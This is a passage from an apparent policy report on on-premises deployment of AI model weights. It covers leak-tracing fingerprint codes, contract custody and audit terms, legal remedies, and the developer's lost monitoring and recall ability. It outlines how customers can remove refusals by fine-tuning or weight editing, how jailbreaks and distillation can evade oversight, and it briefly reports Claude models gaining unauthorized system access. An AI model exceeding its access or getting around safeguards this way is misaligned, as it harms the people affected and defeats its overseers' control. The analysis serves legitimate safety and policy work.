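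The best-known codes come from the mathematician Gábor Tardos. The developer picks a secret probability *p* for each position, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each customer a 1 there with that probability. When a copy leaks, the developer scores each customer at every position. If the leaked copy has a 1, customers who also have a 1 gain √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and the others lose √(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If it has a 0, customers with a 0 gain √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and the others lose √((1 − *p*)/*p*). Sharing a rare symbol with the leaked copy therefore raises a customer's score much more than sharing a common one, while an innocent customer's score averages zero.

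In this example, Banks A and B have pooled their copies, and Hospital C is innocent. Scores are in parentheses.

| Position | Probability of a 1 | Leaked copy | Bank A | Bank B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 (+3.00) | 1 (+3.00) | 0 (−0.33) |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 1 (−1.00) | 0 (+1.00) | 0 (+1.00) |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 0 (+1.00) | 1 (−1.00) | 1 (−1.00) |
| 4 | 90% | 1 | 1 (+0.33) | 1 (+0.33) | 1 (+0.33) |
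| Total | | | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.00 |

The banks could see positions 2 and 3, where their copies differed, and took one symbol from each copy. They could still be traced through position 1, because both copies had the rare symbol there and neither bank could tell that it was part of a mark.

Four positions prove nothing, of course, since an innocent customer could easily score 3.33 by luck. In *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003), the necessary length grows with the square of the number of colluders, and Tardos proved that no code can do better except by a constant factor. An earlier code by Boneh and Shaw grew with the fourth power. Laarhoven and de Weger give a sufficient length of 23.79 × *c*² × ln(*n*/*ε*), where *c* is the number of colluders, *n* the number of customers and *ε* the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent. Tardos's original formula had 100 in place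 of 23.79. For 100 customers and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false accusation, the formulas give these lengths:

| Colluders | Tardos's original length | Laarhoven and de Weger's length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,610 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 10,400 | 2,470 |
| 5 | 28,800 | 6,850 |
| 10 | 115,000 | 27,400 |

Adding customers lengthens the code much less than guarding against more colluders does. With 10,000 customers instead of 100, the code for two colluders needs 40% more positions. If each position takes one secret prompt, the 24,576 prompts that fitted into the Llama model would be enough for five colluders but not ten. Newer ways of reading the codes need fewer positions. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) puts the best length at roughly 2 × *c*² × ln(*n*) for large groups of colluders.

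Neural networks don't always satisfy the marking assumption. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González tried Tardos codes on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and they warn that a merged model may give an answer that none of the colluders' copies would give. They could still identify colluders in their experiments. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues use a simpler method, which puts each secret prompt in the copies of a random subset of customers. In tests with 2,048 copies and three colluders, they almost always caught at least one colluder once each copy had about 500 prompts.

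Liu and colleagues use a far shorter code. With 16 positions and 100 customers, they identified every colluder in groups of up to 20, but with 10,000 customers they did so only in groups of up to five. They tested only plain averaging of the weights, which leaves an equal fraction of each colluder's mark in the file. Colluders who mixed their copies less evenly would presumably be harder to trace.

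Protection against collusion can also reduce accuracy. *ZK-Trace* (2026), another system for jointly trained models, identified a single leaker in every trial, but resisting two or three colluders made each marked copy 4.5 to 6 percentage points less accurate. A developer may not accept that loss. Collusion between ordinary customers seems unlikely, because two banks that pooled their copies would each give the other evidence of a serious breach of contract. A government that had stolen copies from two banks could combine them without that risk.

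### Whom the mark accuses

A mark deters people who expect the developer to see the leaked copy. A bank's managers have a lot to lose if their copy appears on Hugging Face. *BlackCATT* points out that even colluders have no reliable way to estimate their chances of detection. A mark does little to deter a government, which can keep a stolen model to itself.

The mark may also not deter an employee from leaking, because it identifies only the customer. The developer could narrow the search by marking each machine's copy separately. But a customer with three machines would then have three different copies to compare, and Laarhoven and de Weger count such a customer as three colluders. One mark per customer is probably safer, and the customer's access records could be used to narrow down the suspects.

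None of this gets the model back, even if the mark names the right customer on the first day.

A correct match shows which customer's copy leaked, but not who leaked it. An intruder, maintenance contractor or intelligence service that copies the weights from a hospital's server also copies the hospital's mark. If the model then appears online, the evidence points to the hospital, however careful it was. The contract may make the hospital pay even if it wasn't at fault, but the developer still needs to find out how the copy got out, or the thief may take the next version too.

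## Custody duties, audit rights and remedies in the contract

The contract sets out how the customer must guard the weights and how the developer can check that it does. If a leaked copy carries one customer's mark, the contract also largely determines what that customer owes the developer. Google, Mistral and Cohere publish standard terms for software on customers' premises, but a large bank will usually negotiate its own version and keep it confidential.

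### What customers promise

Google's terms for its air-gapped platform set the most detailed security duties. The customer must restrict access to a "reasonable number" of people who need it to deploy or maintain the service. It must keep the hardware in secured rooms, escort visitors, and track custody of any disk that stores Google's models. It must also keep access logs and restrict external storage devices, such as a portable drive that could hold a 2 TB model. A customer that runs the platform itself must install each new release within 30 days of being notified, so keeping a faulty version to exploit it would breach the contract.

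Google's standard terms for Gemini are stricter. Google offers the generative models on its agent platform only on installations that Google operates, and customers may not download any part of the models. Under these terms, a local operator such as Clarence in Luxembourg apparently couldn't offer Gemini on a platform it ran itself.

Mistral gives some customers the weights under an arrangement it calls "Specific Access". For customers who buy through a cloud company or reseller, Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) require them to protect the weights at least as strictly as their own secrets of similar sensitivity. A bank with excellent security must therefore meet a higher standard than a careless company. The terms forbid both "model extraction or stealing attacks" and penetration testing, so a customer needs Mistral's permission to test whether an intruder could reach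 the weights.

Mistral AI's older *Terms of service* for weights on a cloud provider's machines are stricter. They let only authorized employees access the weights, forbid copying them out of the cloud, and give the customer 24 hours to report an incident, including a near miss. Mistral marks each customer's copy differently and promises to destroy its own copy of the marked file after delivery. This makes the mark stronger evidence, because the customer can't easily argue that a leak came from Mistral.

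Cohere's July 2026 terms for customers who buy through a partner cover security much more briefly. The customer is "solely responsible" for the security of its own environment, must keep Cohere's products confidential, and may not distribute them, reverse engineer them, or use them from seven countries, including China and Russia. The agreement has no clause requiring the customer to report a breach, which is surprising because Cohere does most of its business through private deployment.

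AWS's terms for Outposts, an older product that also puts AWS equipment in customers' buildings, suggest what an AI Factory contract might contain. AWS (2026) keeps ownership of the equipment and forbids anyone but its personnel from opening, moving or repairing it without permission, except in an emergency such as a fire. It warns that the equipment may monitor for tampering. The customer is responsible for physical security, and AWS withdraws any promise that depends on AWS controlling the building. Anthropic's conditions for Claude on Bedrock, in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, forbid customers from duplicating or reverse engineering the service or using it to train competing models.

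| Terms | Who may have access, and where | Reporting a breach | Inspection | End of contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, air-gapped | People who need it for deployment or maintenance; approved systems | Promptly | Left to the main agreement | Delete all copies |
| Mistral AI, through a reseller | Authorized users; no location specified | Immediately | Once a year, 30 business days' notice | Destroy within 7 days and certify |
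| Cohere, through a partner | Employees and contractors; seven countries barred | No specific duty | 10 days' notice | Delete within 5 days; certify if asked |
| AWS, Outposts | AWS personnel; a designated facility | No specific duty | Prompt access for AWS staff | AWS recovers the equipment |

None of these terms sets an amount the customer must pay for a leak, requires background checks on people with access, or lets the developer station its own guard. They also don't provide for escrow, in which a third party holds a copy in case the vendor fails. Fees and negotiated liability limits are normally in private documents.

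The contract protects the developer least when a government demands the weights. Mistral's confidentiality clause lets a customer disclose information under a court or government order if it gives Mistral reasonable notice. Cohere makes a similar exception for disclosure required by law. A customer that hands over weights under such an order may therefore not be in breach. An order that forbids the customer to warn the developer would also defeat the notice requirement.

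### How a license audit works

Software vendors have long audited business customers, mainly to collect unpaid fees. An audit usually goes like this:

1. The vendor sends written notice.
2. The two sides agree which sites and systems the auditor will examine, and the auditor promises confidentiality.
3. The customer runs a program that lists every installation, or lets the auditor run it.
4. The auditor compares the list with the license and asks about any differences.
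5. The customer pays for extra use, deletes unauthorized copies, or disputes the findings.

Mistral AI (2026) can audit customers who run its products on their own infrastructure. It can do this once a year, with ten business days' notice, until a year after the contract ends. Customers must give the auditor access to their premises and computer systems, and Mistral pays for the audit unless the auditor finds a breach. Customers with a usage limit must also send Mistral a usage count every quarter. The clause requiring this is still in square brackets on Mistral's website, perhaps left over from a draft.

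Finding stolen weights is harder for an auditor than counting installations. An auditor can search the customer's storage for files whose checksum matches the model's, but this finds only exact copies, because quantizing or re-encrypting a model changes the checksum. The search also won't find a copy on a drive in somebody's desk, and ten business days' notice is enough time to put one there. Audits are much better at finding carelessness, such as a forgotten backup or a test server nobody shut down.

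A bank has good reason to resist a thorough search of its systems, because they often also hold its customers' data. Checking how the model is used is even more intrusive. For example, Google forbids clinical use of its generative AI services, so an auditor checking a hospital's compliance might have to read prompts containing patient records. Banks are also used to conducting audits themselves, since DORA gives them the right to inspect suppliers that support critical functions.

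AWS Outposts customers may not require AWS staff to sign anything as a condition of entry, and AWS treats any such document as void even if its staff sign it. This can be a problem at the many banks that have every visitor sign something. Classified sites certainly require signatures too, so AWS presumably negotiates different terms for them.

On a classified network, the auditor needs a clearance and an official reason to see the system. Security staff will probably forbid outside laptops, and an official has to review any log before it leaves the site. An auditor who discovered that somebody had copied the weights might be legally barred from telling the developer how, or even that it had happened.

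Developers have three main options for checking:

- **Self-certification.** An officer of the customer signs a statement, for instance that it has deleted every copy. Microsoft relies on something similar for offline containers that screen content for harmful material. Customers may use them only for the purpose they declared at registration, and Microsoft may ask them to verify it again. This is cheap and works on any network, but the officer can certify only what the staff have reported. A knowingly false statement could at least support a claim for fraud.
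- **An independent auditor.** For reseller customers, Mistral uses an outside company that has no competing interest and is bound by professional confidentiality. A bank is more likely to admit such a company than the developer's own engineers. However, the developer selects and usually pays it, and a firm that is good at counting licenses may know little about extracting weights from memory.
- **Cleared inspectors.** They can examine a classified system directly, but few people have both a clearance and the right technical knowledge. The government being inspected also grants the clearance and can take it away. OpenAI has cleared researchers for its work with Los Alamos, but it has described their role as advising on safety, not searching for copies.

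For a bank, an independent auditor with access to continuous logs seems the best of these options. A weapons laboratory will probably offer a signed certificate, and the developer could reasonably also ask for occasional visits by a cleared inspector.

### The legal claims

Breach of contract is usually the developer's simplest claim. The developer has to prove what the customer promised, that the customer broke the promise, and what loss resulted. But a contract binds only its parties, so the developer cannot bring this claim against a hacker who steals the weights from a hospital or a stranger who later downloads them.

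Trade-secret law can apply to some of these people. In the United States and the EU, it protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Encryption, access lists and the custody duties described above help a developer show that it took such steps. A developer that gave hundreds of customers readable weights without restrictions would have a much weaker case. Cohere can't claim that the weights of Command A are secret, because it published them.

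The ban on reverse engineering also matters because US trade-secret law doesn't treat reverse engineering as improper in itself. Someone who buys a product may lawfully take it apart to learn how it works, but a customer that has promised not to do this would breach the contract.

Publishing a trade secret can end its legal protection. After decryption programs for DVDs spread online, the industry body that licensed CSS, the DVD encryption system, sued people who had posted them. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an injunction against one of them, Andrew Bunner, because the information had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. Model weights posted on Hugging Face could lose protection in the same way. The original leaker could still owe damages, but the developer would find it hard to use trade-secret law against people who downloaded the file afterwards.

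Copyright would last longer than secrecy, but no court seems to have settled whether it covers weights. US copyright protects original human expression, not the effort or money spent on a work. Weights are numbers that a computer calculates, which suggests that they don't qualify. Developers can reply that people chose the training data, designed the architecture and made many other creative decisions. The EU separately protects investment in databases, but its highest court has held that this protection covers collecting existing material rather than creating new data, so it fits weights poorly. Copyright clearly protects the loader, which is ordinary software.

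This uncertainty extends to anti-circumvention law, which forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. If weights have no copyright, a US developer would have to argue that the customer also broke a lock on something copyrighted, such as the loader. The law may also not cover people who receive the model after someone else has broken the lock. An appeals court rejected MGE's circumvention claim against General Electric over bypassed dongles because MGE had shown only that General Electric used software somebody else had already unlocked. The US law also exempts authorized government intelligence work.

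### The Navy's 429,567 copies

The US Navy's dispute with Bitmanagement, a small German software company, is a useful test of these remedies against a government. The Navy used Bitmanagement's program to view its bases in 3D. It bought 119 licenses between 2006 and 2012 for a total of $36,480, according to the Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), the first of two appeal rulings.

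Bitmanagement normally required each user to contact it for a license key tied to one computer. The Navy couldn't approve this on its secure network, so Bitmanagement supplied keys that worked on any machine. It later added an installer that let administrators put the program on many computers at once. These were reasonable accommodations, but they removed the company's technical control over copying.

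In 2011 the two sides agreed on a replacement. The Navy would use Flexera, a license-tracking program it already had, to limit how many people could run Bitmanagement's software at the same time, so the number of installed copies would matter much less. The Navy began installing Bitmanagement's software across its network in July 2013, but Flexera never tracked the version that ran inside web browsers, so the limit didn't work.

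Bitmanagement sued in 2016. The trial court sided with the Navy because the company had known about the mass installation and encouraged it. In 2021 the Federal Circuit agreed that Bitmanagement had given permission by its conduct, but held that tracking was a condition of that permission. The Navy hadn't met the condition, so its copying was infringement. The judges had to work this out largely from emails because the two sides never signed any of the draft agreements they exchanged. An AI developer would be wise to state in the license itself that the right to run the model depends on keeping the seal, the logs and the tracking in place.

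Winning was worth very little. The Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025) upheld damages based on the licenses the Navy would have bought in a fair negotiation in 2013:

- 597 licenses for individual users × $200 = $119,400
- 100 licenses for simultaneous users × $350 = $35,000
- Total = $154,400

Bitmanagement had asked for $200 for each of the 429,567 copies, a total of $85,913,400. It won less than 0.2% of that, about 36 cents per copy, plus compensation for the delay. The second ruling came eight and a half years after Bitmanagement sued.

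A federal law lets copyright owners sue the US government for infringement only in the Court of Federal Claims, and only for "reasonable and entire compensation". The court bases compensation on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, and it can't award punitive damages or order the government to stop. The law also covers contractors that infringe while acting for the government with its consent, which would probably include the company that runs Los Alamos. A developer could instead claim breach of contract, or argue that the government had taken its property, but the usual remedy for those claims is also money.

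Bitmanagement also had weaknesses that a leading AI developer wouldn't share. It was short of money, sold only a few licenses a year, and competed with free alternatives, so the court thought the Navy would have had more bargaining power. It also insisted on payment per copy and gave the court no other figure. Anthropic or OpenAI could point to high prices and many other buyers. But a court would probably still ask what a license for the government's actual use was worth, which could be far less than the cost of training the model.

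The evidence came mostly from the Navy, the infringer. Its usage logs covered only two of the three years, and only the program's use with one Navy system. For the missing year, the court used the higher of the two known annual counts, 224 users. A developer suing over an air-gapped site would similarly depend on the customer's records.

### What money can and can't replace

The liability limits in published terms mostly protect the vendor. Cohere limits its own liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but that clause doesn't limit the customer's liability to Cohere. Mistral has a similar limit for itself, and its reseller terms add that nothing limits either side's liability for breaking the license, the restrictions on use or the confidentiality clause. A customer that wrongly discloses Mistral's weights therefore has unlimited liability, at least on paper.

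A large bank will probably refuse to sign that and ask for a limit of its own. Suppose it pays $5 million a year. The table compares two possible limits with the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 and the $1 billion cost of training a hypothetical newer model.

| Limit on the bank's liability | Amount | Share of $78 million | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's fees | $5 million | 6.4% | 0.5% |
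| Five years' fees | $25 million | 32% | 2.5% |

Training cost is an imperfect measure of the loss, though, because the developer still has the model. The developer would normally have to prove lost sales or a fall in the model's value, which is hard if the thief is a government that uses the model quietly and never sells it.

Trade-secret law sometimes lets the owner claim the development costs that the thief avoided, which for a frontier model could be the whole cost of training. American appeals courts have differed on when to allow this. In 2020 one upheld a $140 million award against Tata Consultancy Services, based on the costs it had avoided by taking information from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital software. In 2023 another threw out a jury award of about $285 million to the software company TriZetto on a similar basis, partly because TriZetto's secrets had kept their value and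 an injunction already prevented further use. If somebody published a model's weights, neither reason would apply so easily.

Unlimited liability is also worth only as much as the defendant can pay. A bank might be able to pay several hundred million dollars, but the employee who uploaded the file couldn't.

A court can order a customer to stop using a model and delete it. A bank will almost certainly obey, because a judge can punish its officers and it has assets to lose. But deleting one copy doesn't affect the others, and nobody can prove that a hidden copy doesn't exist. An anonymous user who already has the weights may never hear of the order, and a foreign intelligence service will ignore it. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright notices asking websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing it. Those notices also rest on the assumption that copyright protects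 model weights.

Termination rights are similarly hard to enforce on an air-gapped site. Google may end a customer's use of its models immediately if the customer breaks the security rules, but it cannot switch the models off remotely. Unless a license token expires, Google depends on the customer to stop using them.

### Sending weights abroad

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for 18 closely allied countries and territories. Turkey and Brazil weren't among them, so a developer would probably have needed a license to hand such weights to Akbank or Petrobras. A rack that AWS kept under its own control might have qualified for different treatment. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind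 the rule and not enforce it.

The US government had not replaced the rule's controls on weights by the start of 2026. Amazon's announcement of on-premises Claude also suggests that no general ban covers Turkey or Brazil, since it named interested organizations in both. The announcement doesn't establish whether particular models, such as Fable, need a license.

Older export laws and sanctions still restrict whom a developer can supply and for what purpose, whether or not the weights themselves are controlled. The published contracts pass much of the responsibility for compliance to the customer. Cohere requires customers to comply with American, Canadian, British and EU rules, and it can add to its list of barred countries at any time. A customer in a newly barred country would have to stop using a model already running on its premises.

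US rules generally don't count sending properly encrypted technology abroad as an export, with exceptions for certain countries, but they can require permission to send the key. If a future rule covers weights, a developer might be able to ship an appliance containing encrypted weights to Istanbul without a license but need one to send the key.

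## What the developer can no longer see or change

Even if nobody steals the weights, a developer that installs a model on a customer's premises loses much of its control over how people use it. On its own service, the developer can screen requests, close accounts, study logs, and change or withdraw the model within hours. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The table shows what happens to these measures when the model runs on a sealed machine at a customer's site.

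| Measure | Connected site | Air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers (programs that detect or block harmful requests) | Can run beside the model and receive updates | Can run beside the model, but become outdated between deliveries |
| Account bans | The developer may be able to cut off the customer, but the customer manages its own users | Only the customer can remove a user |
| Log review | Possible if the customer lets logs or alerts out | Only if somebody carries them out |
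| Rate limits | The loader can enforce them, and the developer can adjust them | The loader can enforce a fixed limit |
| Rapid patches | Possible | The customer has to bring in and install each one |
| Withdrawal | Possible, by refusing the key or through the operator | When the license token expires |

A customer that can read the weights can escape all of these measures by running the model in other software.

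### Watching for misuse without reading the prompts

Anthropic's monitoring rules for its most capable models are hard to reconcile with the privacy that on-premises customers want. When Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers could use it only if they let AWS send their prompts and its answers to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and allowed human review. Data for every earlier model had stayed within AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

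IT Brief Australia reports that prompts to Fable 5.1 stay with AWS and that Amazon staff may review them for up to 30 days. AWS (2026) says Anthropic's extra rules for such models apply "wherever they're offered". But Zero Operator Access is supposed to cover inference, and Amazon also promises on-premises customers that model providers have no access to their content.

These promises are compatible if software does the reviewing. A classifier can run inside the same protected boundary as the model, read each prompt, and send out only a warning. AWS could also review stored logs after inference without technically breaking its promise, but a customer that bought a rack for privacy would probably object. It isn't clear which method, if either, applies to Fable in an AI Factory. Google's promise to protect prompts in use at connected sites also allows similar software. At an air-gapped site,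 Google learns only what the operator chooses to send.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude for American national security agencies. A monitor gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic also can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Defense Department gets Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners, so a developer can be unable to see how its model is used on another company's platform as well as on a customer's premises.

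The developer also hears less about its own mistakes. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem once it found out. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions three more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. If a model did the same inside a bank's isolated network, Anthropic might never hear of it, and then it wouldn't know what to correct in the next version.

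### Distillation on a private machine

A customer can train an imitation of a model on the model's answers without breaching the protections around it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a congressional committee, according to Just Security.

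Anthropic relied heavily on data about the accounts and requests, in addition to the prompts themselves. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern. IP addresses and other request metadata helped Anthropic trace each campaign to a company, and in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers. Some of Anthropic's industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

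Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt could look harmless on its own, but it became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

On a customer's premises, most of these clues disappear. A single legitimate customer pays the bill, its users have internal network addresses, and no other company sees the traffic. The prompts are still repetitive, but somebody has to look for them to notice.

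A single server could produce as many answers as all three campaigns within months. At 5,000 tokens per second, spread across many simultaneous requests, its yearly output would be:

5,000 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 158 billion tokens

Anthropic didn't publish how long the answers were. If they averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million answers would total 32 billion tokens. A server's speed depends heavily on the model and the chips, so the table gives a range.

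| Tokens per second | Tokens per year | Time to produce 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.5 billion | 370 days |
| 5,000 | 158 billion | 74 days |
| 20,000 | 631 billion | 19 days |

A bank whose staff use the server for eight hours a day could collect answers during the other sixteen. At 5,000 tokens per second, that would take 111 days.

A usage limit wouldn't necessarily prevent this. A limit set at the Go.AI average of 62,500 queries a day would allow nearly 23 million a year, more than the three campaigns combined. Anthropic is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers. If these methods work, they could be deployed with the model at an air-gapped site, but Anthropic gave no results.

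Most banks presumably have no use for an imitation of Claude. The risk is greater with a conglomerate that also develops AI, or with a government that wants a national model and can pass Claude's answers to a local laboratory.

### Patches and recalls

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers.

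The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the finding too minor to justify a recall. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, an older model. Fortune (2026) reports that access to Fable 5 returned after about two weeks.

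An air-gapped site couldn't have followed this schedule without the customer's help. Somebody would have had to carry in the new classifier, and the site would have needed a copy of Opus 4.8 to handle the blocked requests. With 90-day licenses renewed every 60 days, a customer that ignored the recall could have kept using the old version for another 60 days on average. Anthropic would have had no technical means of carrying out the government's order.

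An air gap makes it easier to find jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't think any developer can currently make a model fully resistant to them, so it tries to make them narrow or hard to find and relies on monitoring to catch the ones that succeed. At an air-gapped site, a customer can try thousands of phrasings without the developer noticing, and one that works there may also work on the hosted service.

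### What readable weights allow

A customer who can read the model's weights can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it on examples of complying with dangerous requests, while a customer with a sealed machine has to get past them with prompts. In 2023, researchers removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of training. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where OpenAI could screen the examples. When the customer fine-tunes a model on its own server, the developer doesn't see the examples.

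The customer can also suppress refusals without retraining the model. They compare the model's internal calculations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers, find a pattern associated with refusal, and edit the weights to suppress that pattern. Hobbyists have done this to many open-weight models.

A customer who can read the weights can also distill the model more easily. The customer can record the model's probability for every possible next token, which is more useful for training an imitator than the chosen token alone. The customer can also read any reasoning that the hosted service hides, whereas Moonshot AI had to try to reconstruct Claude's reasoning without access to the weights.

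Some customers have good reasons to change a model. A hospital may want it to learn local terminology, and a defense laboratory may need it to discuss explosives. The developer can train a special version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. It could also let customers fine-tune inside a sealed machine that keeps the new weights encrypted and runs them only after checking that important refusals still work. The checks would have to be good, because a customer could keep trying different training data until the model passed.

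### Who controls government use

In 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. In early 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly because it believed the company could disable or alter Claude during military operations.

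OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department in February 2026, for classified work in the cloud only. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains that cloud deployment lets the company run and update its own classifiers and check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. Cloud-only deployment also keeps OpenAI's models off "edge devices", such as a drone's onboard computer, where they might control autonomous weapons. OpenAI considers this approach safer than relying mainly on a usage policy.

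OpenAI is right about the checking, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its policy on Claude Gov. Its argument about weapons is less convincing, because a drone with a reliable data link could take instructions from a model in a data center. OpenAI also hasn't always insisted on the cloud, as its installation at Los Alamos shows.

The opposing view is that a state shouldn't need a supplier's permission to defend itself. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. The argument is serious because voters can replace a government but not a supplier's management, and an army can't easily plan around a tool that someone else may withdraw.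 Foreign governments have even more reason to worry after the June recall.

But the argument fits the Pentagon's version of Claude poorly. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means to interfere with the deployed model, and ruled the designation unlawful. The department had meanwhile accepted OpenAI's arrangement, which gives the supplier more technical control. The contracts seem to explain why the department treated the two companies differently. OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes" and refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed.

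At the time of the ruling, Anthropic was also fighting a second designation under a different law in another court, Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A Pentagon official later insisted the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

An air-gapped installation largely removes the developer's veto over how its model is used. The developer can decline to renew the license, but it can't stop a particular operation. It therefore has to decide before delivery which uses it will accept, and a government that dislikes its decision can choose another supplier.

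### Oversight that keeps prompts private

Customers have good reasons to keep their prompts from the developer. A healthcare user quoted by InfoQ had a business associate agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic, and so couldn't lawfully share patient data with Anthropic. Lawyers have to protect privileged documents, and banks hold information that could move markets. But monitoring can also help the customer, for example by revealing that someone has stolen an employee's login.

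Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a compromise for cloud customers. Both argue that checking one exchange at a time misses misuse spread over many sessions, so their software needs access to stored conversations. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches the logs for suspicious patterns and sends any alerts to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must then find staff to handle the alerts. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed how long a period the software examines, so outsiders can't judge whether an attacker could escape notice by working slowly.

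OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that send the customer full alerts and send OpenAI only the category and severity. Sending OpenAI even this much matters when the customer is the one misusing the model, because under Anthropic's system the alert might go to the people who ordered the misuse.

A sealed appliance could run similar software as a local filter beside the model, and attestation would show whether the customer had removed it. The filter would use some of the computing power the customer had paid for, and it would miss new jailbreaks until somebody brought in an update. It should be able to block the most dangerous requests rather than only score them, as the Claude Gov monitor does.

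The appliance could also keep a sealed log that opens only with two keys, one held by the customer and one by the developer. Each entry would contain a checksum of the previous one, so deleting an entry would leave a visible break. At 62,500 exchanges a day and 10 kilobytes each, 30 days of entries would take up only about 19 GB. A customer could still destroy the whole log, but the developer could then refuse to renew the license.

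For routine oversight, the developer may need only a page of numbers with each renewal, giving the total queries and the alerts in each category. A security officer can check one page before it leaves an air-gapped site, but checking millions of prompts would be impractical. If the customer renews every 60 days, the developer will learn of misuse about a month late on average. That is too late to stop a cyberattack, but it might interrupt a distillation campaign that needs 74 days. A weapons laboratory may refuse to release even these numbers, because a rise in alerts about one kind of explosive could reveal what the laboratory is working on.

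## What happened when companies shared secret source code

Software companies have let outsiders see their secret source code for decades, usually to win a government's business or get a partner's help. Source code is the text that programmers write, which a compiler turns into the program customers run. Like a model's weights, it costs a lot to produce and very little to copy. Some companies let outsiders read the code under controlled conditions, while others hand over a copy, and several of those copies have leaked. Code that outsiders could only read has mostly stayed secret, as far as anyone knows, though the readers may have learned where its flaws were.

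### Reading rooms and supervised visits

Microsoft launched its Government Security Program to give governments confidence in Windows before they trusted it with national defense or citizens' data (Microsoft, 2003). Governments were particularly worried about backdoors, deliberate weaknesses that let a spy in. Microsoft's *Government Security Program* reports that the program now includes over 40 countries and international organizations, represented by more than 100 agencies. Members can read selected source code for Windows, Office and other products on a read-only website, or visit one of four secure Transparency Centers for deeper analysis. Microsoft usually requires agencies to study the code online before a visit, and gives looking for vulnerabilities as an example of what they might do there.

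Access to source code helps a government find flaws in software that its rivals also use. The government can report a flaw to Microsoft or keep it for spying, and Microsoft can't tell from a visitor log which it has done. China had access to Microsoft's source code from at least 2003. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft has since closed its source-code viewing centers in China, and that nobody had visited one since 2019.

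Nobody has publicly traced a leak to the Government Security Program in more than 20 years. That is a good record, but it may be incomplete. In 2020 somebody posted much of the Windows XP source code on 4chan, and the origin of that leak is still publicly unknown.

In 2016, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) let a Russian company called Echelon inspect the source code of ArcSight, a program that warns analysts of cyberattacks. Echelon did the review on behalf of a Russian defense agency. HPE needed a Russian certificate to sell ArcSight to Russian state bodies. It also sold the program to much of the US military, which used it to guard SIPRNet and other networks. According to Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017), HPE holds such reviews at a research center outside Russia, where its staff supervise them closely and let no code leave.

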